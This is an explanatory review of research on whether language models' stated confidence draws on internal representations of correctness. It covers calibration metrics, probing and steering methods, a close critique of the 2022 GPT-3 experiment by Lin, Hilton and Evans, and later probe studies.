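# Does a language model's stated uncertainty come from uncertainty it already represents internally?

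## Stated confidence, calibration and directions in activation space

Stated confidence, also called verbalised uncertainty, is a language model's estimate, given in its output, of how likely its answer is to be right. It can be a number ("70%") or a phrase ("I think, but am not certain"). Phrases are hard to score because people interpret them differently. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments in which people used or understood "possible" to mean anything from 17% to 89%. Most experiments on language models ask for a number instead.

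A language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, including any percentage it gives for its confidence. That percentage may reflect something the network computed about its answer, or it may just be the kind of number that tends to follow similar answers. To find out which, researchers search the network's activations, the numbers it computes internally while producing its output, for a signal of uncertainty that exists before anyone trains the model to express it.

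In *SteerConf*, Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2025) give the example of a model that is asked "Which one is bigger, 9.8 or 9.10?" and told to add its confidence. It might reply "9.8, 80%", where 80% is its stated confidence. The model also computes a probability for every possible next token. Suppose it gives 55% to starting the reply with "9" and 40% to starting with "The", as in "The bigger number is 9.8". Both openings lead to the same answer, so the 55% mixes uncertainty about wording with uncertainty about the fact. Now suppose someone asks the question ten times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and the model answers 9.8 nine times and 9.10 once. Zhou and colleagues call the share of the most frequent answer, here 90%, answer consistency. Wording doesn't affect it, but a model with a fixed misconception will give the same wrong answer all ten times. The stated confidence, the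 token probability and the answer consistency need not agree.

A model's stated confidence also changes with its instructions, so it partly reflects compliance with the prompt. When Zhou and colleagues asked GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, to count objects, only half of the answers it gave with 100% confidence were right. After they told it to be very cautious and to assign low confidence to most answers, about 90% of the answers it still rated at 100% were right.

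### Measuring stated confidence

Calibration is agreement between confidence and accuracy: of the answers given 70% confidence, 70% are right. Expected calibration error (ECE) turns this into a number. Sort the answers into groups with similar confidence, take the gap between average confidence and the share of right answers in each group, and average the gaps, weighting each group by its size:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |confidence_b − accuracy_b|

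If answers are grouped by stated confidence to measure calibration, the result depends on where the group boundaries fall. The Brier score doesn't use groups. It is the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated confidence and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. If an answer's true chance of being right is q, the expected score for stating p is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is smallest when p equals q. A model with an accurate estimate of q therefore gets a worse expected score if it states anything else. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule.

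AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination, or how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as one half. Random ranking gives an expected score of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

Here are three imaginary models, each with the same seven right answers out of ten.

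| Answer | Right? | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 70% | 80% | 99% |
| 2 | yes | 70% | 80% | 99% |
| 3 | yes | 70% | 80% | 99% |
| 4 | yes | 70% | 60% | 99% |
| 5 | yes | 70% | 60% | 99% |
| 6 | yes | 70% | 60% | 99% |
| 7 | yes | 70% | 60% | 99% |
| 8 | no | 70% | 80% | 90% |
| 9 | no | 70% | 80% | 90% |
| 10 | no | 70% | 60% | 90% |
| Mean confidence | | 70% | 70% | 96.3% |
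| ECE | | 0 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| Brier score | | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| AUROC | | 0.50 | 0.38 | 1.00 |

Model A is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence does not distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. Model B's average confidence also equals its accuracy, but only three of its five answers at 80% are right, compared with four of the five at 60%. Of the 21 ways to pair one of B's right answers with a wrong one, the right answer has higher confidence in 3 and the two tie in 10. Counting each tie as half gives (3 + 5)/21, or 0.38. Model C is badly overconfident, but someone who knew how its confidence relates to its accuracy could catch every error by setting a threshold between 90% and 99%. Model A has the best Brier score, which rewards both calibration and the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones.

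Relabelling C's two numbers as 100% and 0% would make it perfectly calibrated. But no relabelling would make it possible to separate A's right answers from its wrong ones, because its numbers contain no information about which are right. AUROC is therefore more informative than calibration when looking for an internal signal of correctness, and good calibration alone is weak evidence of such a signal.

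### How well leading models do in 2026

Recent measurements of calibration differ a great deal between models. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) asked six models 41 questions about a folder of synthetic financial documents, repeating each question three times. With only the relevant documents in the folder, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave all 123 of its answers a confidence of 90% or more, averaging 98.5%, but only 83% were right. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 gave 97 answers a confidence of 90% or more, averaging 94.5%, and 94.8% of them were right. It gave another 20 answers a confidence in the eighties, and only 65% of those were right. The sample is small, and the automatic grader marks some right answers wrong because of their phrasing, which inflates the measured overconfidence. When the folder also held irrelevant documents, 72% of the six models' wrong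 answers had a confidence of 80% or more, though this fell to about half under a provisional regrading.

Stated confidence can distinguish correct from incorrect answers fairly well. In *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026), the stated confidence of Gemini 3.5 Flash, Qwen3.5 397B and Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached an AUROC of 0.81, 0.81 and 0.85 respectively on one set of tasks. Consistency over ten samples reached only 0.73 to 0.79 for the same models and took ten times the compute. On two other sets of tasks, the AUROC of stated confidence dropped to between 0.66 and 0.75. The models differed more in calibration on those two sets, where Qwen's ECE rose to 0.26 and 0.32 while Sonnet's stayed below 0.08.

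ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, scored 15 models by Brier score on 200 private multiple-choice questions. Some of the questions were unanswerable without having been on the spot, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Guessing among four options and stating 25% earns 0.1875 on average. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, about level with a human tester at 0.105, and five of the fifteen models did worse than the guesser.

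Calibration errors are larger on very hard questions. The leaderboard for Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* covers 2,500 expert-level questions, which the organisers accepted only if leading models of the time failed on them. It uses root-mean-square calibration error, which gives large gaps more weight than ECE does and is never smaller than ECE when both are computed on the same groups. In late November 2026, the top model had an accuracy of 54.8% and a calibration error of 39 points, and the next had 46.5% and 20 points. Both measures have improved considerably since the test came out, when accuracies were below 10% and calibration errors were above 80 points.

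*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan et al., 2026), a preregistered study of 11 models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, found an average confidence of 88% and an accuracy of 79%. Like people, the models were overconfident on hard tests and underconfident on easy ones. This pattern is probably partly statistical. If confidence follows accuracy only loosely, accuracy falls further than confidence on hard tests and rises further on easy ones. A single figure for overconfidence therefore means little without the test's difficulty.

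Calibration and ranking also differ, even more sharply, when a model forecasts its success before attempting a problem, which is a different task from rating its confidence in a finished answer. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to pick open conjectures in geometry that it had at least an even chance of settling. On the 87 valid ones, its average forecast was 62%, but it settled only nine, about 10%. ECE was 0.51, while AUROC was 0.71. The model settled three of the eight conjectures it had given a chance in the 80s (percent) and two of the 42 it had given a chance in the 50s. The AUROC is a rough estimate because there were only nine successes, some of which shared a method of proof.

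Stated confidence in leading models thus carries information about correctness, though how much varies with the model and the test. Determining where that information comes from requires access to the activations, because a model could achieve a decent AUROC just by giving lower confidence on questions that look hard, without using any information about how it produced its answer. ffrench-Constant and colleagues also caution that such numbers may partly reflect prompt framing and instruction-following.

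### Reading and changing activations

Today's language models are transformers, networks built from a stack of layers. At each token position, the model holds a vector, which in a large model is a list of several thousand numbers. Each layer computes a result from this vector and from information at earlier positions, then adds that result to the vector. The running total is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the current position into probabilities for the next token.

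A direction is a fixed vector in this space. The projection of an activation on it (how far the activation extends along it) may measure some property, such as whether the model's answer is right. Two dimensions are enough to show how this works. Suppose a model answers four questions and someone records the residual stream just after each answer:

- right answers: (3, 4) and (11, −2)
- wrong answers: (0, 0) and (8, −6)

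Neither coordinate alone separates the two groups. The right answers average (7, 1) and the wrong ones average (4, −3). Subtracting the second average from the first gives the difference-in-means vector, (3, 4). Scaled to length one, this vector is (0.6, 0.8), and it is a correctness direction because both right answers have a projection of 5 on it and both wrong answers have a projection of 0.

A linear probe learns such a direction from labeled examples. It takes a weighted sum of the coordinates and adds a constant, and training adjusts the weights until the result predicts whether an answer is right or wrong. With weights 0.6 and 0.8 and a constant of −2.5, the result is positive for both right answers and negative for both wrong ones. In real data the two methods can return different vectors, because a probe can use correlations between coordinates, which a difference of averages ignores.

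A model's later layers determine whether it uses the direction. Suppose the later layers of one network, called connected, compute a stated confidence of 50% plus 8 points for every unit of projection on (0.6, 0.8). It states 90% for both right answers and 50% for both wrong ones. A second network, called disconnected, has the same four activations, but its later layers start from 50% and add 4 points for every unit of projection on (0.8, −0.6), which is at right angles to the correctness direction. It states 50% for one right answer and one wrong answer, and 90% for the other two, which gives an AUROC of 0.5. A probe on the activations gets a perfect score in both networks.

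Interventions tell them apart.

- Steering adds a multiple of a direction while the model runs. Adding (3, 4) to the wrong answer at (0, 0) raises the connected network's confidence from 50% to 90% and leaves the disconnected network's at 50%.
- Ablation removes an activation's component along a direction. Taking out the correctness component turns (11, −2) into (8, −6). The connected network then states 50% for everything, while nothing changes in the disconnected one.
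- Activation patching copies an activation from one run into the same place in another. Putting (11, −2) in place of (8, −6) moves the connected network from 50% to 90% and has no effect on the other.

Patching replaces the whole vector, so the runs must be carefully matched. If (3, 4) replaces (8, −6), the disconnected network's confidence falls from 90% to 50% because the component along (0.8, −0.6) changes, and that component has nothing to do with correctness. The vector (0.8, −0.6) is an expressed-uncertainty direction, meaning that adding it changes how uncertain the network sounds. Even a striking effect from steering along it would not be evidence that the network bases its stated confidence on its chances of being right.

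### Present, used, amplified

These distinctions leave three claims that writers on the subject easily run together.

The weakest claim is that the signal is present. If it is, a probe trained on some questions should pick out right answers on new ones, and do so better than a predictor that sees only the topic and apparent difficulty of the question. Probes at chance in every layer would count against the claim, although a linear probe can miss a signal that is stored nonlinearly. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) gives a clear example from Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model tuned to follow instructions. On trivia questions, the model's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.554, and nearly 98% of the confidences were at the maximum. The entropy of the first token, which measures how widely the model spreads its token probabilities, had an AUROC of 0.701. Linear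 probes scored between 0.619 and 0.837 depending on layer and position, with the best result in a middle layer at the last token of the answer. The comparison slightly favours the probes, because they were trained on labelled right and wrong answers and the stated confidence was not. Still, the model's activations contained information about whether its answers were right, and very little of it reached the stated confidence.

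The claim that a model uses its internal correctness signal when it states its confidence is causal, so only an intervention can test it. Strengthening the correctness direction should raise stated confidence, weakening it should lower it, and adding random vectors of the same length should do neither. The answer should stay the same, because otherwise the model may be reporting its confidence in a different answer. If stated confidence still tracks accuracy just as well after the direction is ablated, the model either was not relying on that direction or holds a second copy of the signal elsewhere. Results from very large steering vectors are weak evidence either way, because such vectors push activations into regions that later layers never receive in normal operation. Researchers have found directions that make a model sound more or less sure, but such a direction supports the claim only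 if it also carries information about correctness.

Amplification is the claim that fine-tuning a model on stated confidence strengthens a representation that already existed, or connects it to the output. The claim builds on a 2022 experiment on GPT-3 by Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans. Better stated confidence after training cannot establish amplification, because training could also have built a new detector of hard topics. An experimenter can test the claim by finding the correctness direction before training and examining the same direction afterwards. If training strengthens the representation, right and wrong answers should lie further apart along that direction, relative to the spread within each group. If training connects it to the output, the probe's score may not change, but steering along the direction should now change stated confidence where it did not before. If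 ablating the direction in the trained model leaves its new skill at stating confidence intact, the training most likely taught it something else.

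## The 2022 GPT-3 experiment that proposed latent uncertainty features

The amplification claim goes back to an experiment on GPT-3, a 175-billion-parameter language model OpenAI released in 2020. In *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) fine-tuned GPT-3 to state its confidence after each answer to an arithmetic question. The stated confidence stayed moderately calibrated on kinds of questions left out of the training. They proposed that GPT-3 already had internal features related to whether its answers were right, and that fine-tuning trained it to use them. They called these features latent because GPT-3 had them before fine-tuning but wasn't using them, judging by its poor calibration.

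This is the version of amplification in which training connects a signal to the output without having to strengthen the signal. The paper calls the evidence tentative. In slides for a talk, Lin and colleagues answered "Maybe" to the question of whether the fine-tuned model uses features of the pre-trained one.

### Arithmetic questions with averaged labels

Lin and colleagues wrote a test suite called CalibratedMath for the experiment. It has 21 arithmetic tasks, which they split into sub-tasks by the number of digits and the number format ("1000" or "1,000"). The tasks form three groups:

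- Add-subtract has seven tasks in 109 sub-tasks, all with a single right answer, such as "What is 14 + 27?" or finding the next number in 4, 14, 24, 34.
- Multiply-divide has eight tasks, also with single right answers, including division, remainders, percentages and fractions.
- Multi-answer has six tasks with several right answers each, such as naming any prime number below 208 or two numbers that sum to 25.

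The researchers trained GPT-3 on Add-subtract and tested it on Multi-answer and Multiply-divide. GPT-3's median accuracy was 21% on Add-subtract and 65% on Multi-answer, so to be well calibrated on Multi-answer, it had to express much higher confidence than it had seen in most of its training examples. Multiply-divide was slightly harder than Add-subtract.

Arithmetic suited the experiment because GPT-3's mistakes differ from people's. GPT-3 beat most people on a computer security quiz but struggled with questions like 2 × 3 × 7, so it could not become calibrated by copying how sure people sound. Smaller models would not have worked because they got so few answers right that always stating 0% confidence would have been reasonably calibrated.

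To make the training labels, Lin and colleagues sampled 100 questions from each sub-task, collected GPT-3's answers before fine-tuning, and measured its accuracy on the sub-task. They labeled all 100 examples with that accuracy, whether the individual answer was right or wrong. For example, GPT-3 got about 61% of one type of subtraction right, so one training example pairs the correct answer 952 − 55 = 897 with a confidence of 61%. This produced about 10,000 examples, but training stopped after about 2,700.

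The averaging allows labels between 0% and 100%. A single answer is either right or wrong, so its own label could only be 0% or 100%, and a model that learned from such labels and always chose the most likely one would never give a confidence of 61%. Reinforcement learning with a proper scoring rule would also avoid this problem, because it rewards the model's stated confidence according to whether the answer was correct. Lin and colleagues considered that approach more principled but found supervised training easier through OpenAI's API. They acknowledged that their method might, for example, assign low confidence to 10 × 10 = 100, because GPT-3 gets most two-digit multiplications wrong.

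In one version of the experiment, the model stated a percentage. In the other, it chose among five labels, each covering 20 percentage points. The model rated the same fixed set of answers from the original GPT-3 in both versions, so training could not improve the scores by improving the arithmetic.

### Scores on new kinds of question

Lin and colleagues compared stated confidence with three alternatives. The answer logit is the normalised probability that GPT-3 assigned to its own answer, without further training. For the indirect logit, they fine-tuned GPT-3 to judge a given answer true or false, labelling each answer individually by whether it was right, and took the probability of the token "True" as the confidence. The constant baseline gives every answer the same confidence, set to the value that scores best on the training set.

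The table gives Brier scores and calibration errors, and lower is better for both. The calibration error is like ECE, except that every group contains the same number of answers.

| Source of confidence | Multi-answer: Brier | Multi-answer: calibration error | Multiply-divide: Brier | Multiply-divide: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated percentage | 0.220 | 0.164 | 0.155 | 0.190 |
| Stated label (one of five) | 0.290 | 0.240 | 0.127 | 0.106 |
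| Answer logit | 0.374 | 0.337 | 0.104 | 0.094 |
| Indirect logit | 0.337 | 0.384 | 0.117 | 0.071 |
| Constant baseline | 0.341 | 0.311 | 0.153 | 0.085 |

These figures come from the version that Lin and colleagues posted on 13 June 2022, two weeks after the first. The paper's main results and its later comparison with simpler predictors give different scores for stated confidence because, according to an appendix, the main results use percentages and the later comparison uses the five labels.

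On Multi-answer, stated percentages have a much better Brier score than the constant baseline and about half its calibration error. On Multiply-divide, their Brier score only matches the baseline's, and their calibration error is more than twice as large. The five labels do better than percentages on Multiply-divide and worse on Multi-answer.

A reader of a forum post by Lin, Hilton and Evans found this pattern odd, since a model could guess the difficulty of multiplication and division from the number of digits. The constant's scores suggest an explanation. A constant's Brier score is a(1 − a) plus the squared gap between the constant and a, where a is the accuracy on the test set. That gap is also its calibration error. On Multi-answer the gap is 0.311, which adds 0.097 to the constant's Brier score. The model's calibration error was 0.164, so its average stated percentage was off by at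 most that much, which adds no more than 0.027 to its score. At least 0.070 of the model's 0.121 advantage over the constant, more than half, therefore came from higher average confidence on an easier set of questions. On Multiply-divide the model could gain almost nothing this way, because the constant was already close to the test-set accuracy.

Raising the average is still an achievement for a model trained mostly on low labels. But the model can do this just by recognising that the questions are easy, without any information about whether a particular answer is right.

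The rest of the advantage requires discrimination. Subtracting the 0.097 from the constant's score leaves 0.244, the best Brier score any constant could get on Multi-answer. Percentages beat it with 0.220, which is only possible if right answers tended to get higher confidence than wrong ones. On Multiply-divide, the best possible constant would score 0.146, which the five labels beat but the percentages don't.

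Training in the opposite direction gave weaker results. When Lin and colleagues trained on Multiply-divide and tested on Multi-answer, percentages had a Brier score of 0.363 and a calibration error of 0.407, compared with 0.401 and 0.395 for the constant. They point out that labels above 50% were rare in this training set because GPT-3 did so badly on the tasks. They also suspected that the fine-tuned model could only state percentages that had appeared among its training labels. This failure is therefore weak evidence about the internal signal, since the model may have represented that the new questions were easy without having been trained to say so.

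### Four arguments for latent features

Lin and colleagues first considered whether GPT-3 had just learned to report its token probabilities. They argued against this because stated confidence did much better than the answer logit on Multi-answer, and the errors of the two measures were only moderately correlated across sub-tasks on Multiply-divide.

The comparison on Multi-answer favours stated confidence by design. "Name any number smaller than 621" has hundreds of right answers, and a model that spreads its probability over them assigns each a low probability even though nearly all are right. Still, the result counts against simple copying, because a model that copied the answer logit would have been just as underconfident. A moderate correlation also rules out exact copying, though the model may have used the token probabilities as one of several inputs.

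The answer logit, which needed no training, had the best Brier score of all the methods on Multiply-divide. It also had the best score when Lin and colleagues trained on Multiply-divide and tested on Add-subtract, with 0.155 compared with 0.164 for the five labels and 0.170 for percentages. Both forms of stated confidence had lower calibration error in that test, however. The original GPT-3's token probabilities therefore carried information about its accuracy on questions with a single right answer, and no probe was needed to extract it.

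They next considered surface heuristics, such as giving lower confidence when the numbers are longer. They trained a logistic regression, a simple statistical model, to predict the same labels from the number of digits, the operator and the number format. It had a Brier score of 0.297 on Multi-answer and 0.177 on Multiply-divide, with calibration errors of 0.312 and 0.185.

The paper compares these scores with those of the five labels, which are much better on Multiply-divide but only 0.007 better in Brier score on Multi-answer. Percentages have a much better Brier score than the regression on Multi-answer, but their calibration error on Multiply-divide is slightly worse. Neither form of stated confidence comfortably beats the heuristics on both test sets by both measures.

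The regression was also a weak baseline. It was trained only on addition and subtraction, so it could not learn how much harder a remainder or a prime number makes a question. On the test sets, only the digits and the format could help it much. GPT-3 was pre-trained on a large amount of text about mathematics and could have learned far more about which problems are hard, including those with operations outside the fine-tuning data. That knowledge would be a feature from pre-training, but it would be about the question and not specifically about GPT-3's answer. In the slides, Lin and colleagues limited their conclusion to the heuristics they had tested.

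Only the third argument is based on internal representations. Lin and colleagues obtained an embedding, a vector that summarises a text, for each question together with GPT-3's answer. They trained a linear probe on the embeddings to predict whether the answer was right. The probe generalised only slightly. On Multiply-divide, its calibration error was 0.142, and its Brier score of 0.140 was better than the constant baseline's 0.153 and slightly better than the best possible constant's 0.146. On Multi-answer, its Brier score of 0.312 was better than the constant baseline's but worse than those of the surface heuristics.

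The paper also plots a two-dimensional projection of the Multiply-divide embeddings, in which right and wrong answers are reasonably well separated. The plot is hard to interpret because the projection was trained on right and wrong answers, and the paper doesn't make clear whether those were the same answers it plots. When vectors have thousands of dimensions, a trained projection can separate the points it was trained on even if their labels are random, provided there are few enough points. The probe's scores are better evidence because they measure performance on kinds of question it wasn't trained on.

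A bigger difficulty is that the embeddings came from a different network than the one that gave the answers. According to *Text and Code Embeddings by Contrastive Pre-Training* (Neelakantan, Xu and colleagues, 2022), OpenAI built its embedding models by starting from GPT weights and then training the network to give similar vectors to neighbouring passages from the internet and dissimilar vectors to unrelated ones. The embedding is the last layer's vector at an end-of-text marker.

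Lin and colleagues expected similar results from the pre-trained GPT-3, but the paper doesn't include that test. In their forum post, they less carefully call the vectors pre-trained GPT-3's embedding. They may well be right about the results. The extra training matched up neighbouring passages, which doesn't seem a likely way to learn whether sums are correct, so any such information in the embeddings probably came from the original weights. The extra training could even have removed some of it. But the argument still depends on a guess about pre-trained GPT-3 from measurements on a different network.

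Even a successful probe on GPT-3 itself would not show whether the uncertainty it found was GPT-3's own. The embedding network read a finished question and answer, so its features could help predict whether the answer was right without reflecting any uncertainty GPT-3 had when answering. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) describes fine-tuning two models, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B, to predict which of their own and each other's answers to exam questions were right. Given the answers, Qwen predicted Llama's correctness better than Llama did. The paper concludes that models have little special knowledge of their own correctness. If that holds for GPT-3, the latent features are better described as general information about whether an answer is right than as GPT-3's own uncertainty.

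The last argument comes from prompting GPT-3 with examples instead of fine-tuning it. Lin and colleagues placed a new random sample of up to 50 training examples before each test question. When they used the same examples every time, the model tended to copy the confidence given in the last example. They then averaged the five most likely confidence tokens, weighted by probability. GPT-3 was poorly calibrated with few examples, improved from 25 onwards, and with 50 was nearly as well calibrated as the fine-tuned model.

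Fifty examples cover fewer than half of the 109 sub-tasks, so Lin and colleagues thought it unlikely that GPT-3 was learning new features from them. This is the most persuasive of the four arguments. A prompt doesn't change a model's weights, so whatever GPT-3 used to rate its answers must have been available after pre-training. The averaging makes the comparison with fine-tuning slightly uneven, but it only improved the fine-tuned model's Brier score on Multi-answer from 0.220 to 0.215.

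We can't tell from the 50 examples which existing features GPT-3 used. It may have learned from them that long numbers go with low confidence, and it certainly represented the length of numbers before anyone asked for its confidence. More recently, ffrench-Constant and colleagues needed only a prompt to get stated confidence from the 15 models in their benchmark, so current models may be able to do this partly because of training their developers have already done.

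### Question types or individual answers

The averaged labels matter for all four arguments because a network could fit them perfectly by recognising each of the 109 sub-tasks and stating its average accuracy, without using GPT-3's answers. To handle new tasks, it would also need a general way to estimate difficulty. Nothing in the training would push it to distinguish a correct answer, such as 897, from a wrong one.

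The Brier scores don't settle whether GPT-3 went further, because they pool all the sub-tasks, and lower confidence on the harder types is enough to improve a pooled score. Comparing the model's confidence in right and wrong answers within a sub-task would help, as would swapping a right answer for a wrong one to see whether confidence drops. The paper reports neither of these simple tests, although its abstract describes the model as sensitive to uncertainty in its own answers.

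The reason training stopped early gives one hint that the model's stated confidence reflected information about individual answers. As training continued, the model fitted the averaged labels better, but its Brier score against the actual right and wrong answers levelled off or got worse. If the stated confidence had depended only on the type of question, moving it closer to each type's average accuracy should have improved the Brier score too. The model may have distinguished between individual answers to some extent at first, and gradually stopped doing so as it trained on the averaged labels. The hint is weak, though, because training minimised a loss on the probabilities of label tokens, and that loss can fall without the stated percentages getting any closer to the averages.

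Unlike stated confidence, the indirect logit was trained on labels that described single answers. On Multiply-divide it had a better Brier score and a lower calibration error than either form of stated confidence. On Multi-answer it did far worse than stated percentages. Lin and colleagues attributed this to overfitting, because they couldn't use their early-stopping method for the indirect logit. The two methods therefore differ in more than their labels, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of averaging. Later researchers moved away from averaged labels. *ConfTuner* (2025) describes early fine-tuning methods as typically mapping whole categories of question to preset confidence values, and contrasts them with newer methods that estimate confidence for each question.

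### Names as confidence labels

For the five-label version, Lin and colleagues first tried the words "lowest", "low", "medium", "high" and "highest". They then tried five arbitrary names, "john", "sam", "matt", "dan" and "tom", which worked very slightly better. The scores the paper reports for confidence expressed in words are the scores for these names.

In pre-training, GPT-3 had seen many uses of "high" and "low" for degrees of confidence, and presumably none in which "sam" was more confident than "john". If fine-tuning had mainly strengthened an existing habit of putting doubt into words, the ordered words should have had an advantage over the names. They didn't, so fine-tuning probably created the link between the model's internal state and the label. The fine-tuned model also seemed unable to state any percentage missing from its training labels. This is consistent with that explanation,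 since it suggests that the model treated numbers as separate labels and did not use their scale.

This is compatible with latent features, which the hypothesis describes as unconnected to stated confidence before training. If GPT-3 already had a signal of correctness, training could link it to any five tokens. But the result is equally compatible with training having taught GPT-3 to sort types of question into five groups. The names are evidence that GPT-3 learned the link from signal to label during training, but they don't show whether the signal existed beforehand.

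The comparison is weak evidence in any case, because the difference was very small and the paper gives no scores for the ordered words. Ordinary words might also have had a disadvantage that cancelled their initial advantage, because people use "high confidence" for things they find easy, and different things were easy for GPT-3.

Lin and colleagues worked through OpenAI's API, which did not give them access to the fine-tuned GPT-3's activations. Their evidence consists of the model's outputs and the embeddings of a related network. They did not look for a correctness direction in the fine-tuned model's activations, or steer or ablate one. Even if the latent features exist, the experiment does not show that the fine-tuned model uses them when it states its confidence. With open models, researchers can at least probe the same network that produced the answers.

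### Calibration as evidence of honesty

Lin and colleagues were interested in calibration partly as a step towards honest AI. They define a model as honest if it can communicate in natural language everything it represents internally, without misrepresenting any of it. They distinguish this from truthfulness, which means avoiding false statements, so a model that reports a false belief is still honest. In their forum post, they connect the work to eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report its internal knowledge.

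"Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words" argues that if GPT-3 is calibrated on a diverse range of questions, it is probably being honest about its own internal confidence. A model could instead be calibrated without being honest, for example by imitating a calibrated person whose beliefs it does not share. But GPT-3 is good and bad at different things than people are, so if it imitated a person, that person's confidence levels would not match its accuracy.

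This addresses imitation of people, but not the possibility that GPT-3 could have learned its own track record, which the training labels make plausible. A student who has seen enough marked tests may know that she gets about one in five long divisions right, and can say "20%" after each one without any sense of whether that particular answer is right. Her confidence is calibrated, is about her own ability and isn't copied from anyone, but it doesn't report anything she noticed while working out the answer. On new kinds of problem, she would have to compare them with the old ones, and she might do that fairly well too.

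A model can also be honest in this sense without being calibrated. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, propose a measure that compares how decisively a model words an assertion with how confident it is internally. If a model is equally likely to give either of two contradictory answers, it should hedge, and the measure penalises hedging too much as well as too little. A model with a firm misconception would score well by stating it firmly, but would still be badly calibrated.

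The honesty argument depends heavily on testing diverse questions, and the experiment had little variety. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the content and format of the questions didn't change much between training and testing, and they suggest also testing history, biology, long answers and forecasting. In a reply under the forum post, one of them guessed that fine-tuning on simple mathematics wouldn't help with forecasting questions.

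## What models encode about their own correctness before they are trained to report it

Researchers with access to a model's weights, which Lin, Hilton and Evans lacked, can look for an internal signal of correctness before the model is trained to state its confidence. They have found activations that predict correctness in many pretrained models, but it is less clear whether those activations reflect whether the particular model knows the answer or only how hard the question is for language models in general.

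### P(True) and P(IK)

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic introduced two measures of how well a model can assess its own answers. They tested the company's own models, which had 800 million to 52 billion parameters and, in most experiments, no training beyond pretraining.

P(True) is the probability a model gives to an answer being right. To measure it, researchers sampled an answer to a question, put both into a new prompt that asked whether the proposed answer was (A) True or (B) False, and took the model's probability for (A). This method requires no training. It also avoids the problem that an answer can be worded in many ways, because the model only has to choose between two letters.

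Without examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%. Twenty examples helped a lot, though they improved calibration more than AUROC. On tasks with short answers, showing the model five of its own samples before asking about one of them also helped. When the largest model gave an answer a P(True) above 50%, that answer was much more likely to be right than its answers overall. Models of every size were better at telling right answers from wrong ones when the answers came from small models. A model probably has more trouble spotting its own mistakes because they are the wrong answers it finds plausible.

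P(IK), where IK stands for "I know", is the probability that the model will answer a question correctly, estimated before it answers. To make training labels, Kadavath and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each trivia question. If 20 were right, they added to the training set 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know". They gave the network an extra output, read it at the last token of the question, and trained the whole network on these labels.

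This training changed all the weights, so P(IK) is not a probe of the original model, and its success on new trivia questions could come from something the training built. Success on other kinds of question is better evidence of an existing signal, because the trivia labels contain no information about which arithmetic or programming problems the model gets right. The table gives the AUROC of P(IK) for the largest model.

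| Test questions | Trained on trivia only | Trained on trivia, arithmetic, story completion and code |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Story completion | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| School maths word problems | 0.624 | 0.752 |

Neither training set included the maths word problems. P(IK) generalized from trivia to every other task, but only weakly outside arithmetic. The high score on arithmetic may be the least impressive, since the length of the numbers is a good guide to how hard a sum is. Calibration generalized less well than ranking. On story completion, P(IK) was low for almost every question, whether or not the model could answer it.

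P(IK) also changed with information in the prompt, although Kadavath and colleagues had trained it only on bare questions. The largest model had a P(IK) of 18% when asked which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013. P(IK) rose to 78% when a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame came before the question. In maths problems, good hints raised P(IK) more than misleading ones, and hints for a different problem lowered it. P(IK) therefore can't just be a stored average for each topic. But an article containing the answer makes a question easier for any reader, so the result doesn't show that P(IK) measures anything specific to this model.

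### Linear probes on sixteen datasets

In *Pretrained LLMs Learn Multiple Types of Uncertainty*, Cohen, Fahn and de Melo (2025) trained only probes and left the models' weights unchanged. They used six pretrained models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, and three versions with further training. Their 16 datasets cover common sense, factual recall, questions with lists of answers, school science, maths word problems and programming.

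They had each model answer the questions and labelled each question by whether the answer was right. For every layer, they then trained a logistic regression on the residual stream h that the model produced for the question:

score = u · h + b

Cohen and colleagues call the vector u an uncertainty vector. It is a correctness direction with its sign reversed, so a positive score predicts a wrong answer. Each combination of model, layer and dataset has its own vector. The probe uses activations from before the model starts its answer.

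Cohen and colleagues list the accuracy of the best layer for each dataset. Averaging over the 16 datasets gives these figures:

| Model | Mean accuracy of the probes |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 67.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 68.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | 72.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 68.9% |
| Mistral-7B, "I don't know"-tuned | 67.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 72.3% |
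| Qwen3-14B, instruction-tuned | 72.0% |

The probes are more than 50% accurate for every model, so the activations contain some information about whether the coming answer will be right. It is hard to tell how much, because the paper compares the accuracies with a random baseline of 50%, which is appropriate only if the model answers half of the questions correctly. If the model answers 70% correctly, a probe that always predicts "right" is 70% accurate.

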